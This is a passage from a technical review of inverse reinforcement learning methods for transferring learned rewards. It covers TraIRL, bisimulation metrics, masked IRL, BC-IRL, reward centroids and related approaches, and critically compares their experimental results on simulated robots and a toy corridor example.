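Transfer failed in an Ant experiment where leg 0 was disabled in both source tasks but was the only working leg in the target task. The source tasks therefore included no examples of how to use it. TraIRL scored 152, the baselines scored between 131 and 169, and the expert scored 1,655. Adapting the encoder with a single expert trajectory from the target task raised TraIRL's score to 1,397.

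Gui and Doshi attribute the failure to a shift in the distribution of abstract states, which violates the first condition of their theorem. A bisimulation would have helped only if it could match leg 0 with another leg. An MDP homomorphism could in principle do this for a symmetrical robot by relabelling the actions of one leg as those of another. TraIRL has no such mechanism, so it has to learn from data that moving forward on leg 0 resembles moving forward on leg 1.

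#### A different robot and a different task

Gui and Doshi also transferred a reward from Ant to Half Cheetah, whose states have 17 dimensions instead of 27. The Ant encoder cannot process Half Cheetah states, so the learner trains a new one. An additional loss encourages each new abstract state to keep its meaning when the learner decodes it into an Ant state and encodes it again. With one expert trajectory from Half Cheetah, the resulting policy scored 5,379, which is 84% of the expert's score.

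A version without any expert trajectory scored 4,822, but it had to be told that the expert would reach a high forward speed. The learner replaced the low speeds in its own trajectories with high ones and treated the altered states as examples of success. High speed is most of the goal in a running task, so the result provides little evidence about inferring an unknown reward from demonstrations.

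Tests with an assistive robot arm show more clearly where an abstract reward can fall short. In the source tasks, the arm fed a person who either sat still or had tremors, and in the target task it had to scratch an itch. Because the goal positions differed, Gui and Doshi gave both TraIRL and the baselines an extra reward for reaching the goal in the target task.

| Method | Learned reward only | With the added goal reward |
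|---|---|---|
| I2L | −19.55 | −10.07 |
| TraIRL | −20.13 | −3.82 |

The expert scored −1.18. With the learned reward alone, TraIRL did no better than I2L, so the abstraction did not supply the new goal. Once the designer added the goal, the abstract reward seems to have guided the agent to it more effectively. Gui and Doshi report a correlation of 0.86 between the transferred reward and the true one, but even a strongly correlated reward can omit the part that specifies where the agent should finish.

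A further experiment used eight feeding and scratching tasks as sources and four drinking tasks as targets. TraIRL scored between 25.0 and 29.8, I2L between 20.1 and 24.4, and the expert between 25.7 and 35.7. TraIRL had a higher average than I2L in all four target tasks, but several of the differences are about as large as the reported standard deviations.

### Where the gain comes from

Gui and Doshi removed parts of TraIRL and varied two of its settings in the Half Cheetah tasks. The gradient penalty keeps the discriminator's scores from changing too sharply between similar abstract states, which is necessary for estimating the Wasserstein distance. The code penalty keeps abstract states close to a standard normal distribution.

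| Version | Source, rear disabled | Source, front disabled | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method (gradient penalty 10, code penalty 0.1) | 4,404 | 4,359 | 5,835 |
| No autoencoder loss | 4,099 | 4,132 | 1,084 |
| No discriminator loss | −134 | −118 | −181 |
| No reward loss | −148 | −138 | −189 |
| Gradient penalty 1 | 4,646 | 4,602 | 3,228 |
| Gradient penalty 5 | 4,499 | 4,314 | 3,989 |
| Gradient penalty 100 | 173 | 156 | 150 |
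| Code penalty 0.05 | 4,323 | 4,471 | 4,541 |
| Code penalty 0.25 | 4,430 | 4,234 | 4,548 |
| Code penalty 0.5 | 3,807 | 3,889 | 4,089 |

The autoencoder loss made little difference in the source tasks but accounted for most of the score in the target task. This is the paper's best evidence that the form of the abstraction affects how well a reward transfers. However, the version without the loss still has an encoder, which the discriminator trains, so the experiment doesn't compare having an abstraction with having none.

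A gradient penalty of 1 gave the best scores in both source tasks, so a learner that chose its settings there would pick it and then score 3,228 in the target task. Every baseline scored higher than that in the main experiment, using its default settings. A penalty of 10 was best in the target task, but finding this out requires scoring policies under the target's true reward, which an IRL learner lacks. The results therefore show that TraIRL can find a reward that transfers well, but not that a user could identify the right settings in advance.

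The learned reward also transferred better when it came from two source tasks. On the robot with no disability, the method scored 5,835 with two sources, compared with 3,159 when it learned only from the robot with a disabled rear leg and 3,352 when it learned only from the one with a disabled front leg. The rear-leg reward scored 4,867 in its own task but 533 with the front leg disabled, and the front-leg reward scored 5,319 in its own task but 832 with the rear leg disabled. These results fit the theory for experts in different environments, since a second environment rules out rewards that explain behaviour in only one.

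The choice of reward learner had an even larger effect. Gui and Doshi combined the abstraction with two other IRL algorithms in the Ant tasks. Adversarial IRL scored 2,272 and 2,766 in the two target tasks, compared with 2,918 and 3,157 for TraIRL. Successor feature matching, which learns how often a policy will encounter each feature in the future, scored 72 and 53, despite doing well in the source tasks. Gui and Doshi attribute the low scores to its predictions, which depended on the old dynamics and were not retrained. An abstraction that supports a transferable reward can therefore fail when another part of the learner depends on the old environment.

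#### Measuring the abstraction itself

Gui and Doshi use the Wasserstein distance to compare the distributions of states that experts visit in different tasks. Between the two Half Cheetah source tasks, the distance is 1.37 for the original states and 0.36 for the abstract states. The distances from the sources to the target also fall, from 2.83 and 2.10 to 0.62 and 0.55. They interpret these reductions as evidence that the abstraction removes differences between tasks.

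The policy scores are stronger evidence than the distances, because distances in the original and abstract state spaces are hard to compare. Dividing every code by ten would divide the abstract distances by ten without changing which states share information, and an encoder that gave every state the same code would reduce them to zero. A fairer comparison divides the distance to the target by the distance between the two sources. In Half Cheetah, these ratios are 1.7 and 1.5 for abstract states and 2.1 and 1.5 for original ones, a modest improvement. For the first Ant source, they are 2.2 and 2.4 for abstract states and 1.6 and 1.7 for original ones, so the targets are further away after abstraction, relative to the distance between the sources.

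Gui and Doshi tested the encoder's sensitivity by changing one dimension of the state at a time and measuring how much the code changed. In both robots, forward speed had the most influence, and it is also what a running task mainly rewards. This shows that the encoder picked up a relevant feature, but a simple reward based on forward speed might transfer just as well. The experiments include no baseline that uses forward speed as a hand-picked feature, so they cannot separate the value of learning an abstraction from the value of finding this one feature.

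### Neural networks trained on bisimulation distances

The evidence about learned bisimulations comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. When states are camera images, no algorithm can list all the pairs and compute their distances. Zhang, McAllister and co-workers therefore proposed training an encoder so that the distances between codes match an on-policy bisimulation metric. Their method, deep bisimulation for control, repeatedly draws pairs of recorded states and reduces a loss of the form

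L(s, t) = ( ‖z_s − z_t‖ − |r_s − r_t| − γ W(P̂(· | z_s, a_s), P̂(· | z_t, a_t)) )²

Here z_s and z_t are the codes, r_s and r_t are the recorded rewards, and P̂ is a learned model that predicts the next code. The last two terms are the right-hand side of the metric's equation. Training moves the codes together if the distance between them is larger than the sum of these two terms, and apart if it is smaller. Training should therefore remove an image's background from the code if the background affects neither rewards nor the parts of the state that predict them.

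The method predicts a normal distribution over the next code to avoid solving a transport problem for each pair. The 2-Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions has a simple formula, which in one dimension is √((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. If the means differ by 3 and the standard deviations by 4, the distance is 5.

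Modelling transitions with a normal distribution relies on an assumption about the environment that may not hold. If a slippery floor leaves an agent either in the middle or at the right end, a normal distribution puts probability on codes between the two, where the agent never is. *MICo* (2021) points out that, to learn the metric correctly, earlier neural methods all had to assume smoothly varying rewards and transitions, deterministic transitions, or normally distributed transitions.

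*MICo* replaces the Wasserstein distance with the average distance between independently sampled next states, which a learner can estimate from recorded transitions. This simplifies the calculation, but a state can then have a nonzero distance from itself. Suppose an agent that always moves right is in a state with no reward that leads to the middle or the right end with probability ½ each. Two independent samples differ half the time, and the middle and the right end are 1 apart under this policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, the state's distance from itself is 0.9 × ½ × 1 = 0.45. An IRL learner that grouped states by a fixed threshold would have to allow for this, because two identical states could be too far apart to merge.

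### Collapse when rewards are sparse

When all the recorded rewards are zero, all three terms of the loss vanish if the encoder gives every state the same code and the model predicts that code as the next one. This is the neural version of putting all states in one class. The codes may converge gradually. If γ = 0.9, the largest distance between any two codes starts at 5, and each round of training fits the distances exactly, then without rewards no two codes can be more than 1.74 apart after ten rounds, or more than 0.05 apart after 44.

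*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) traces such failures to an underconstrained dynamics model and, when rewards are sparse, to an unstable relationship between the size of the codes and the reward signal. Codes can therefore become too large as well as too small. One of the paper's remedies limits the size of the codes, which is possible because the range of rewards limits how far apart two states can be. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, for instance, no distance can exceed 10.

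A size limit stops the codes from growing but does not keep them distinct when there are no rewards. To separate them, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong add intrinsic rewards, which the algorithm computes itself, and another loss that requires the codes to retain information about the agent's actions. They report that the resulting method handles sparse rewards better and solves control tasks with distracting images on which earlier methods fail. The added loss resembles the use of inverse dynamics in action-bisimulation.

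#### What an inferred reward would do

These experiments used the true reward, but an IRL learner would have to use its own estimate in the loss. Early in training, that estimate may be close to zero everywhere, so the encoder would start to merge states before the demonstrations had much influence. A reward network that takes only the codes as input could then no longer assign those states different rewards. The scheme that alternates between a reward and a partition has the same problem and cannot undo a merge, whereas a neural network merges states gradually and can still separate them if the demonstrations also train the encoder. TraIRL has some protection because its decoders cannot reconstruct different states from a single code.

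A reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can also produce the wrong distances. No demonstration in the corridor can rule out a constant bonus at every blue position. If the learner infers a bonus of 0.5, the distance between matching red and blue states is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 instead of 0. An encoder trained on this reward would separate the colours even though the expert treats them alike.

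Potential shaping can have a larger effect. When the earlier shaping function, with Φ = 20 at the right end, is applied only in the red corridor, the standard bisimulation distance between the two right ends rises from 0 to about 191. The worst-case sequence of actions alternates between left and right, so the agent in the red corridor repeatedly incurs the shaping penalty for leaving the right end and receives the bonus for returning.

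An ordinary reinforcement learning agent doesn't face this ambiguity, because its recorded rewards determine the metric. In IRL, a penalty on large or unnecessarily complicated rewards might favour the version that treats red and blue alike, but the result would then depend on the penalty as well as the demonstrations. Success with neural bisimulation in ordinary reinforcement learning therefore doesn't show that the same loss would work with an inferred reward, even one that reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly.

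## Comparison with other ways to make learned rewards generalise

Demonstrations in the red corridor carry no information about rewards in the blue one, so a method that extends a reward from red to blue must get that information elsewhere. Bisimulation uses the transition probabilities and an assumption about which features matter to the expert. Other methods use a description of the states, a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, or demonstrations from more experts and tasks. Many of these methods are designed for other problems, such as new dynamics or a new goal position, and may do well on those even if they fail in the blue corridor.

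### Describing the states

If a designer describes states by features, a reward that depends on those features applies to any state that has them. Gaussian-process IRL also learns how much each feature matters. Leaving out a small noise term, its kernel is

k(s, t) = σ² exp(−½ Σ_k λ_k (x_k(s) − x_k(t))²)

Here x_k(s) is the value of feature k in state s, and λ_k is its learned weight. A penalty favours weights near zero, so the method tends to ignore features that do not help explain the demonstrations. If colour is coded as 0 or 1 and has weight λ, the rewards at the red and blue right ends have a correlation of exp(−λ/2), which is 1 for λ = 0 and 0.37 for λ = 2. Raising this weight does almost nothing to help explain red demonstrations, so the penalty pushes it towards zero. The method then assigns the red corridor's rewards to the blue corridor without any evidence that the expert is indifferent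 to colour.

*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* tested the method on a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. States near objects of two particular colours had a positive reward, and states near only the first colour had a negative one. No weighted sum of the two features can express this pattern. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the learned rewards performed as well as the true one and transferred well to new grids.

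FIRL, an earlier method, builds features by combining simple ones. It did worse in this test, probably because it assumes an optimal expert and the demonstrations contained mistakes. Demonstrations from a red corridor would not lead it to build a feature that involves colour. Relational IRL describes states by relations between objects, so a reward for being next to the right-hand wall would also apply in a green corridor with five positions.

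#### Asking a language model what matters

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, let a language model decide which parts of the state are relevant. The model reads an instruction, such as "stay away from the laptop", and a description of the state. It returns a mask m, with m_j = 1 if component j of the state matters and 0 if it does not. The learner then fits a reward to the demonstrations by maximum-entropy IRL, with an added penalty

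Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r(s^(j)) − r(s)|

where s^(j) is the state s with random noise added to component j. The penalty discourages the reward from changing when only irrelevant components change.

A language model given the instruction "go to the right end" would probably mark colour as irrelevant. The penalty would then push each red position and its blue counterpart towards the same reward. Of the methods compared here, this is the closest to grouping the states by position, and it fails in the same way if the expert cares about colour. Unlike bisimulation, it does not check that actions have the same effects in both corridors, and unlike an MDP homomorphism, it cannot match moving right in one corridor with moving left in its mirror image.

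Hwang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state consists of 19 numbers, and there are 242 possible preferences, such as staying close to the table and away from the laptop. They scored each learned reward by how often it ranked the better of two trajectories higher. A method that used the instruction only as an input to the reward network needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach a comparable score. VietNamNet reported this figure as "nearly five times". The comparison measures how well rewards rank trajectories in one simulated task, so the figure may not hold for other tasks or for policies trained on the reward.

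On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences, Hwang and colleagues used each learned reward to choose the best trajectory from a test set. The choices lost 45% less true reward with masks from the language model than with the method without masks, and 59% less with perfect masks.

The language model mostly made the less harmful mistake of marking irrelevant components as relevant. Given clear instructions, it marked every relevant component, but about a fifth of the components it marked were irrelevant. Given ambiguous instructions, such as "stay away" without an object, it missed about 9% of the relevant components. Missing a relevant component is like merging two states that the expert values differently. Demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mask because the penalty only discourages differences. Deleting the masked components entirely worked much less well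 with the language model's masks.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

A learner can also improve generalisation without extra information about the states, by changing how it chooses among the rewards that explain the demonstrations. Adversarial IRL restricts the choice to rewards that depend only on the state. It trains a discriminator D to tell the expert's transitions from those of the learner's current policy, improves the policy using log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, and repeats.

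*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proved that such a reward remains valid when the dynamics change, provided that the true reward depends only on the state and the original dynamics meet the decomposability condition that Gui and Doshi discuss. In the corridor, the theorem therefore covers both colours only after the learner has merged them. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the existing theory for adversarial methods does not hold when actions have random outcomes. Its method adds an estimated transition model to the reward shaping and does better in stochastic versions of simulated walking tasks.

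#### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

Adversarial and maximum-entropy methods tend to assign high rewards near the demonstrations and low rewards elsewhere, so an agent that starts far from the demonstrations gets little guidance. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it copies the expert's actions more closely. In each round, the learner improves its policy under the current reward and compares the new policy's actions with the expert's. It then differentiates through the policy update to find how a change in the reward would have reduced the mismatch.

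For example, suppose the agent stands in the red middle, moves left or right with equal probability and takes one step. With a learning rate of 1, the expected policy update raises the log-odds of moving right by

¼ × (r_right − r_left)

where r_right and r_left are the rewards at the two ends. If the expert moved right here, the learner raises r_right and lowers r_left. A difference of 4 between them would raise the probability of moving right from 0.5 to 0.73. The update lowers the left end's reward even if the expert's demonstration began there, whereas a method that rewards all demonstrated states would raise it. No blue reward appears in the formula, because the agent cannot reach a blue state from a red one. BC-IRL can therefore learn about red states that the agent explores and the expert never visited, but it learns nothing about the blue corridor unless the reward function has some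 built-in reason to treat the colours alike.

The main test used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target point. The 100 demonstrations had targets in a cube with 20 cm sides, and the hardest test drew targets from a cube with 55 cm sides, so fewer than 5% of the test targets fell in the demonstrated region. Agents trained from scratch on the BC-IRL reward succeeded in 76% of attempts, compared with 34% for adversarial IRL. On the original targets, the success rates were 100% and 96%, so most of the difference appeared only with new targets.

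Part of BC-IRL's advantage is that agents learn faster from its reward. In a simpler navigation task with new starting points, agents trained on the BC-IRL reward ended at a squared distance of 0.04 from the goal, and those trained on the adversarial reward ended at 0.53. With three times as much training, agents using the adversarial reward reached 0.08. The adversarial reward already peaked near the goal, but it gave too little guidance on the way there. Bisimulation does not solve this problem because a class reward of 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere gives no more guidance than the original reward.

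#### Averaging over the feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, look for the policy with the smallest average loss over a bounded part of the feasible set, rather than for the single correct reward. As in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, this is the optimal policy for the average reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid.

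The result depends on which rewards the average includes. Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others. In the corridor, if the rewards of the three positions are independent and uniform, always moving right is optimal with a probability of about 32%, while staying put at both ends and moving right from the middle is optimal with a probability of only 1.7%. Lazzati and Metelli therefore limit values and advantages, which measure how an action's Q-value compares with the value of the state. With these limits, each policy the expert might demonstrate receives the same total weight.

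This choice leads to simple formulas. For a Boltzmann expert whose policy π_E covers every state, the centroid is, apart from its scale,

r(s, a) = log [π_E(a | s) / max_a′ π_E(a′ | s)]

In the corridor with β = 1, moving right from the middle gets 0 and moving left gets log(0.153/0.847) = −1.71, which is the difference between the two actions' Q-values, 7.29 − 9.00. For an optimal expert, a simpler formula gives 1 to the expert's action in each visited state and 0 to the others.

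In states missing from the data, the centroid estimate for an optimal expert gives every action the same reward (½ in the corridor). All policies in the blue corridor therefore tie, as they do under an independent Bayesian prior. If the learner computed the centroid on the position classes instead, moving right would get a reward of 1 in both colours. The two techniques could therefore be combined, although Lazzati and Metelli do not test this.

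The centroid also attaches rewards to actions, so, like the shaped reward in the earlier example, it fails if left and right swap effects. Lazzati and Metelli reversed the directions of movement in 10-by-10 grids and found that the resulting policies tended to repeat the expert's actions. By contrast, averaging over uniform position rewards would give about −0.29, −0.24 and 0.50 for an expert who always moves right, so the planner would still head for the right end after the swap. The uniform prior, though supposedly biased, does better here because it builds in the assumption that the expert cares about places rather than actions.

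The centroid has the advantage of needing little data and no knowledge of the transition probabilities. If an optimal expert visits all three red positions in every episode, the theorem guarantees an exact estimate with 95% confidence from five six-step demonstrations. The grid simulations illustrate how the resulting policies behave but do not score them under a true reward.

### Using more experts or tasks

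A learner given demonstrations from several sources can look for what the demonstrations have in common. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) warn in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* that pooling the sources can create false associations.

Suppose one expert supplies 90 demonstrations and starts in blue nine times out of ten, while another supplies 10 and starts in red nine times out of ten. Both want the right end, and the learner's own episodes start in each colour equally often. The pooled demonstrations are then 82% blue. A discriminator that receives only the colour as input assigns a reward of log(0.82/0.5) = 0.49 to blue and log(0.18/0.5) = −1.02 to red, although neither expert cares about colour. This preference could mislead an agent that can change colour.

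Ovinnikov and colleagues keep the experts' data separate. For each expert, they measure how quickly rescaling the learned reward would improve its fit to that expert's data, and they penalise the square of this rate. The reward can still depend on a feature that has the same relationship to expert behaviour in every group. In the example, blue is a sign of expert behaviour in one group and of non-expert behaviour in the other, so the penalty discourages a reward that depends on colour.

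This does not help if every demonstration is red. If the learner also practises in the blue corridor, every group's data associate blue with non-expert behaviour, so the penalty does not remove the association. The reward is then low throughout the blue corridor and gives the agent no information about which way to go.

In their main experiments, Ovinnikov and colleagues learned a reward from ten demonstrations for each of five robots simulated in MuJoCo, then changed the robot's body mass and trained a new policy on the learned reward. Adding the penalty to adversarial IRL raised the new policy's true reward on all five robots, for example from 581 to 1,880 on Ant, where the expert scored 3,168.

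On some robots, a simpler gradient penalty like the one in TraIRL would have produced much of the improvement. On Half Cheetah, plain adversarial IRL scored 2,046, compared with 4,389 with the simpler penalty and 4,478 with the invariance penalty. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the simpler penalty did slightly better. The "diverse experts" in these experiments were trained policies with random noise in their actions, which is a narrower kind of diversity than that among people with different habits. Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty separately for each robot and regard this need for tuning as the method's main limitation.

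#### Separating dynamics from goals

*ConTraIRL* addresses a target task that combines familiar dynamics with a familiar goal, when no source task has had both together. One encoder produces a code z_d for the dynamics and another produces a code z_g for the goal. Training pulls two expert states' dynamics codes together if the states share the same dynamics and the same phase of the task, even if the goals differ. It does the reverse for the goal codes. The reward of a state is

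R(s) = z_d(s) · z̄_d + z_g(s) · z̄_g

where z̄_d and z̄_g are the average codes of expert states in the same phase. The learner takes z̄_d from source tasks with the target's dynamics and z̄_g from source tasks with the target's goal.

On four MuJoCo robots, ConTraIRL's learned rewards produced 93% to 97% of the expert's return in new combinations. TraIRL, Gui and Doshi's earlier method with a single abstraction, achieved 50% to 57%. The two methods performed equally well when only the dynamics varied. On a simulated assistive arm with new combinations of obstacles and tasks, ConTraIRL succeeded in 62% of attempts, compared with 31% for the best alternative.

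These results depend on a lot of supervision. The environment supplies labels for the dynamics, the goal and the phase of the task, and the learner also receives 20% of the states from one expert trajectory in the target task. With 10% of the states, the score on Half Cheetah fell from 95% of the expert's return to 53%, and with none it fell to 4%. The separation is also incomplete, since a small classifier could predict the goal from the dynamics code with 44% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

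To use this method in the corridor, a designer could label colour as the dynamics and the desired end as the goal. Demonstrations of reaching both ends in the red corridor and the left end in the blue corridor would then cover both parts of the combination "blue, right end". Demonstrations in the red corridor alone would not, because none of the source tasks would include blue. Computing a bisimulation requires knowing how moves work in the blue corridor, but it does not require expert demonstrations there.

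#### Learning from related tasks

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, consider a learner with a few demonstrations of the target task, many demonstrations of related tasks and the chance to practise in the target environment. Their reward has two parts:

R(s, a, s′) = D(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

The discriminator D takes a demonstration and estimates whether an action in a given state would be expert behaviour for the demonstrated task. By training on many tasks, D learns what expert behaviour has in common across them. The function p estimates how many steps a state is from the nearest expert state, so the second part rewards the agent for getting closer to one.

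The second part resembles potential shaping with Φ = −λp but leaves out the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, it equals true shaping minus 0.1λp(s′), so it also gives the agent a small lasting preference for staying near expert states.

If the target demonstrations are all red, p gives no guidance in the blue corridor. Training makes p as large as possible while limiting the difference between neighbouring states to one step. Since no blue state leads to an expert state, p reaches its upper limit everywhere in blue, with no differences between states. The related tasks could still help if they include both colours, because the discriminator may learn to ignore colour and recognise moving right in blue as expert behaviour. The method relabels states as expert when the discriminator is confident enough, which would give p blue expert states to measure distances from.

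Liu and Zhang's method averaged 81.2% success across nine navigation and manipulation tasks, 24.7 percentage points above the average from choosing the best baseline separately for each task. The best single baseline, which copied actions without learning a reward, averaged 40.7%. Their method led on eight tasks and scored 94.1% against 96.0% on the ninth, a maze. On one door-locking task, its 57.6% had a margin of error of about 32 points, so its lead over the best baseline's 52.0% is uncertain. The gap narrowed with 200 target demonstrations, when the method reached 85% on five tasks, against an average of 70% for three of the baselines. Related tasks are therefore most useful when demonstrations of the target task are scarce.

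### Why the scores cannot be ranked

No common benchmark compares bisimulation-based IRL with these methods. Most of them were tested on different tasks, against different baselines and with different information.

| Method | Main assumption | Kind of generalisation | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation classes | Equal rewards within each class, known transitions | Unvisited states | No direct test in IRL | Bound on lost reward |
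| Gaussian-process IRL | Known features, few of them relevant | New layouts with the same features | Grids with coloured objects | As good as the true reward from 16 demonstrations |
| Masked IRL, Hwang and colleagues | A language model can identify irrelevant features | New preferences and object layouts | Simulated handover of a mug | Comparable accuracy to the unmasked method, which needed 4.7 times the demonstrations |
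| BC-IRL, Szot and colleagues | The agent can explore during training | New starts and goals | Reaching with a robot arm | 76% success, 34% for adversarial IRL |
| Reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli | No extra information about the reward | New dynamics and constraints | 10-by-10 grids | Illustrations without scores |
| Invariant rewards, Ovinnikov and colleagues | Separate data from experts with a shared goal | New dynamics | Five MuJoCo robots | Better than plain adversarial IRL on all five |
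| *ConTraIRL* | Labels and some expert states from the target | New combinations of dynamics and goals | Four MuJoCo robots | 93% to 97% of expert return |
| Generalize and Guide, Liu and Zhang | Related demonstrations and practice in the target | New variations of a task | Nine navigation and manipulation tasks | 81.2% success, 24.7 points above the best baselines |

Ranking methods across papers is unreliable even when the robot is the same, because scores also depend on the task and the available information. On Half Cheetah, TraIRL reached 91% of the expert's return in Gui and Doshi's experiments. In the *ConTraIRL* experiments, it reached 97% with a fixed goal and 55% when the goal also varied.

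### A bound compared with tests on harder tasks

Some of the other methods also come with theorems, but most cover different risks. The theorem for adversarial IRL covers changes in dynamics, and Lazzati and Metelli's sample bounds show how many demonstrations are enough to estimate the centroid. Zhan and colleagues bound the error in the reward and the resulting difference in performance for their stochastic setting. The transfer result in *ConTraIRL* assumes that the dynamics and goal codes are perfectly separate, and shows that the agent's average codes match the expert's, but not that the agent earns as much reward.

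Bisimulation instead gives a condition under which two states may share a reward, and bounds the loss when they meet it only approximately. The part of the bound that comes from reward differences would also apply to a mask that made the reward independent of colour.

Most of the alternatives have been tested on walking robots and robot arms, which have too many states to list for partition refinement. Success rates on these tasks are evidence that a method can cope with realistic variation, which a bound on reward loss in a small corridor does not provide. However, success rates do not show how much reward the agent could lose after a change that the tests did not include.
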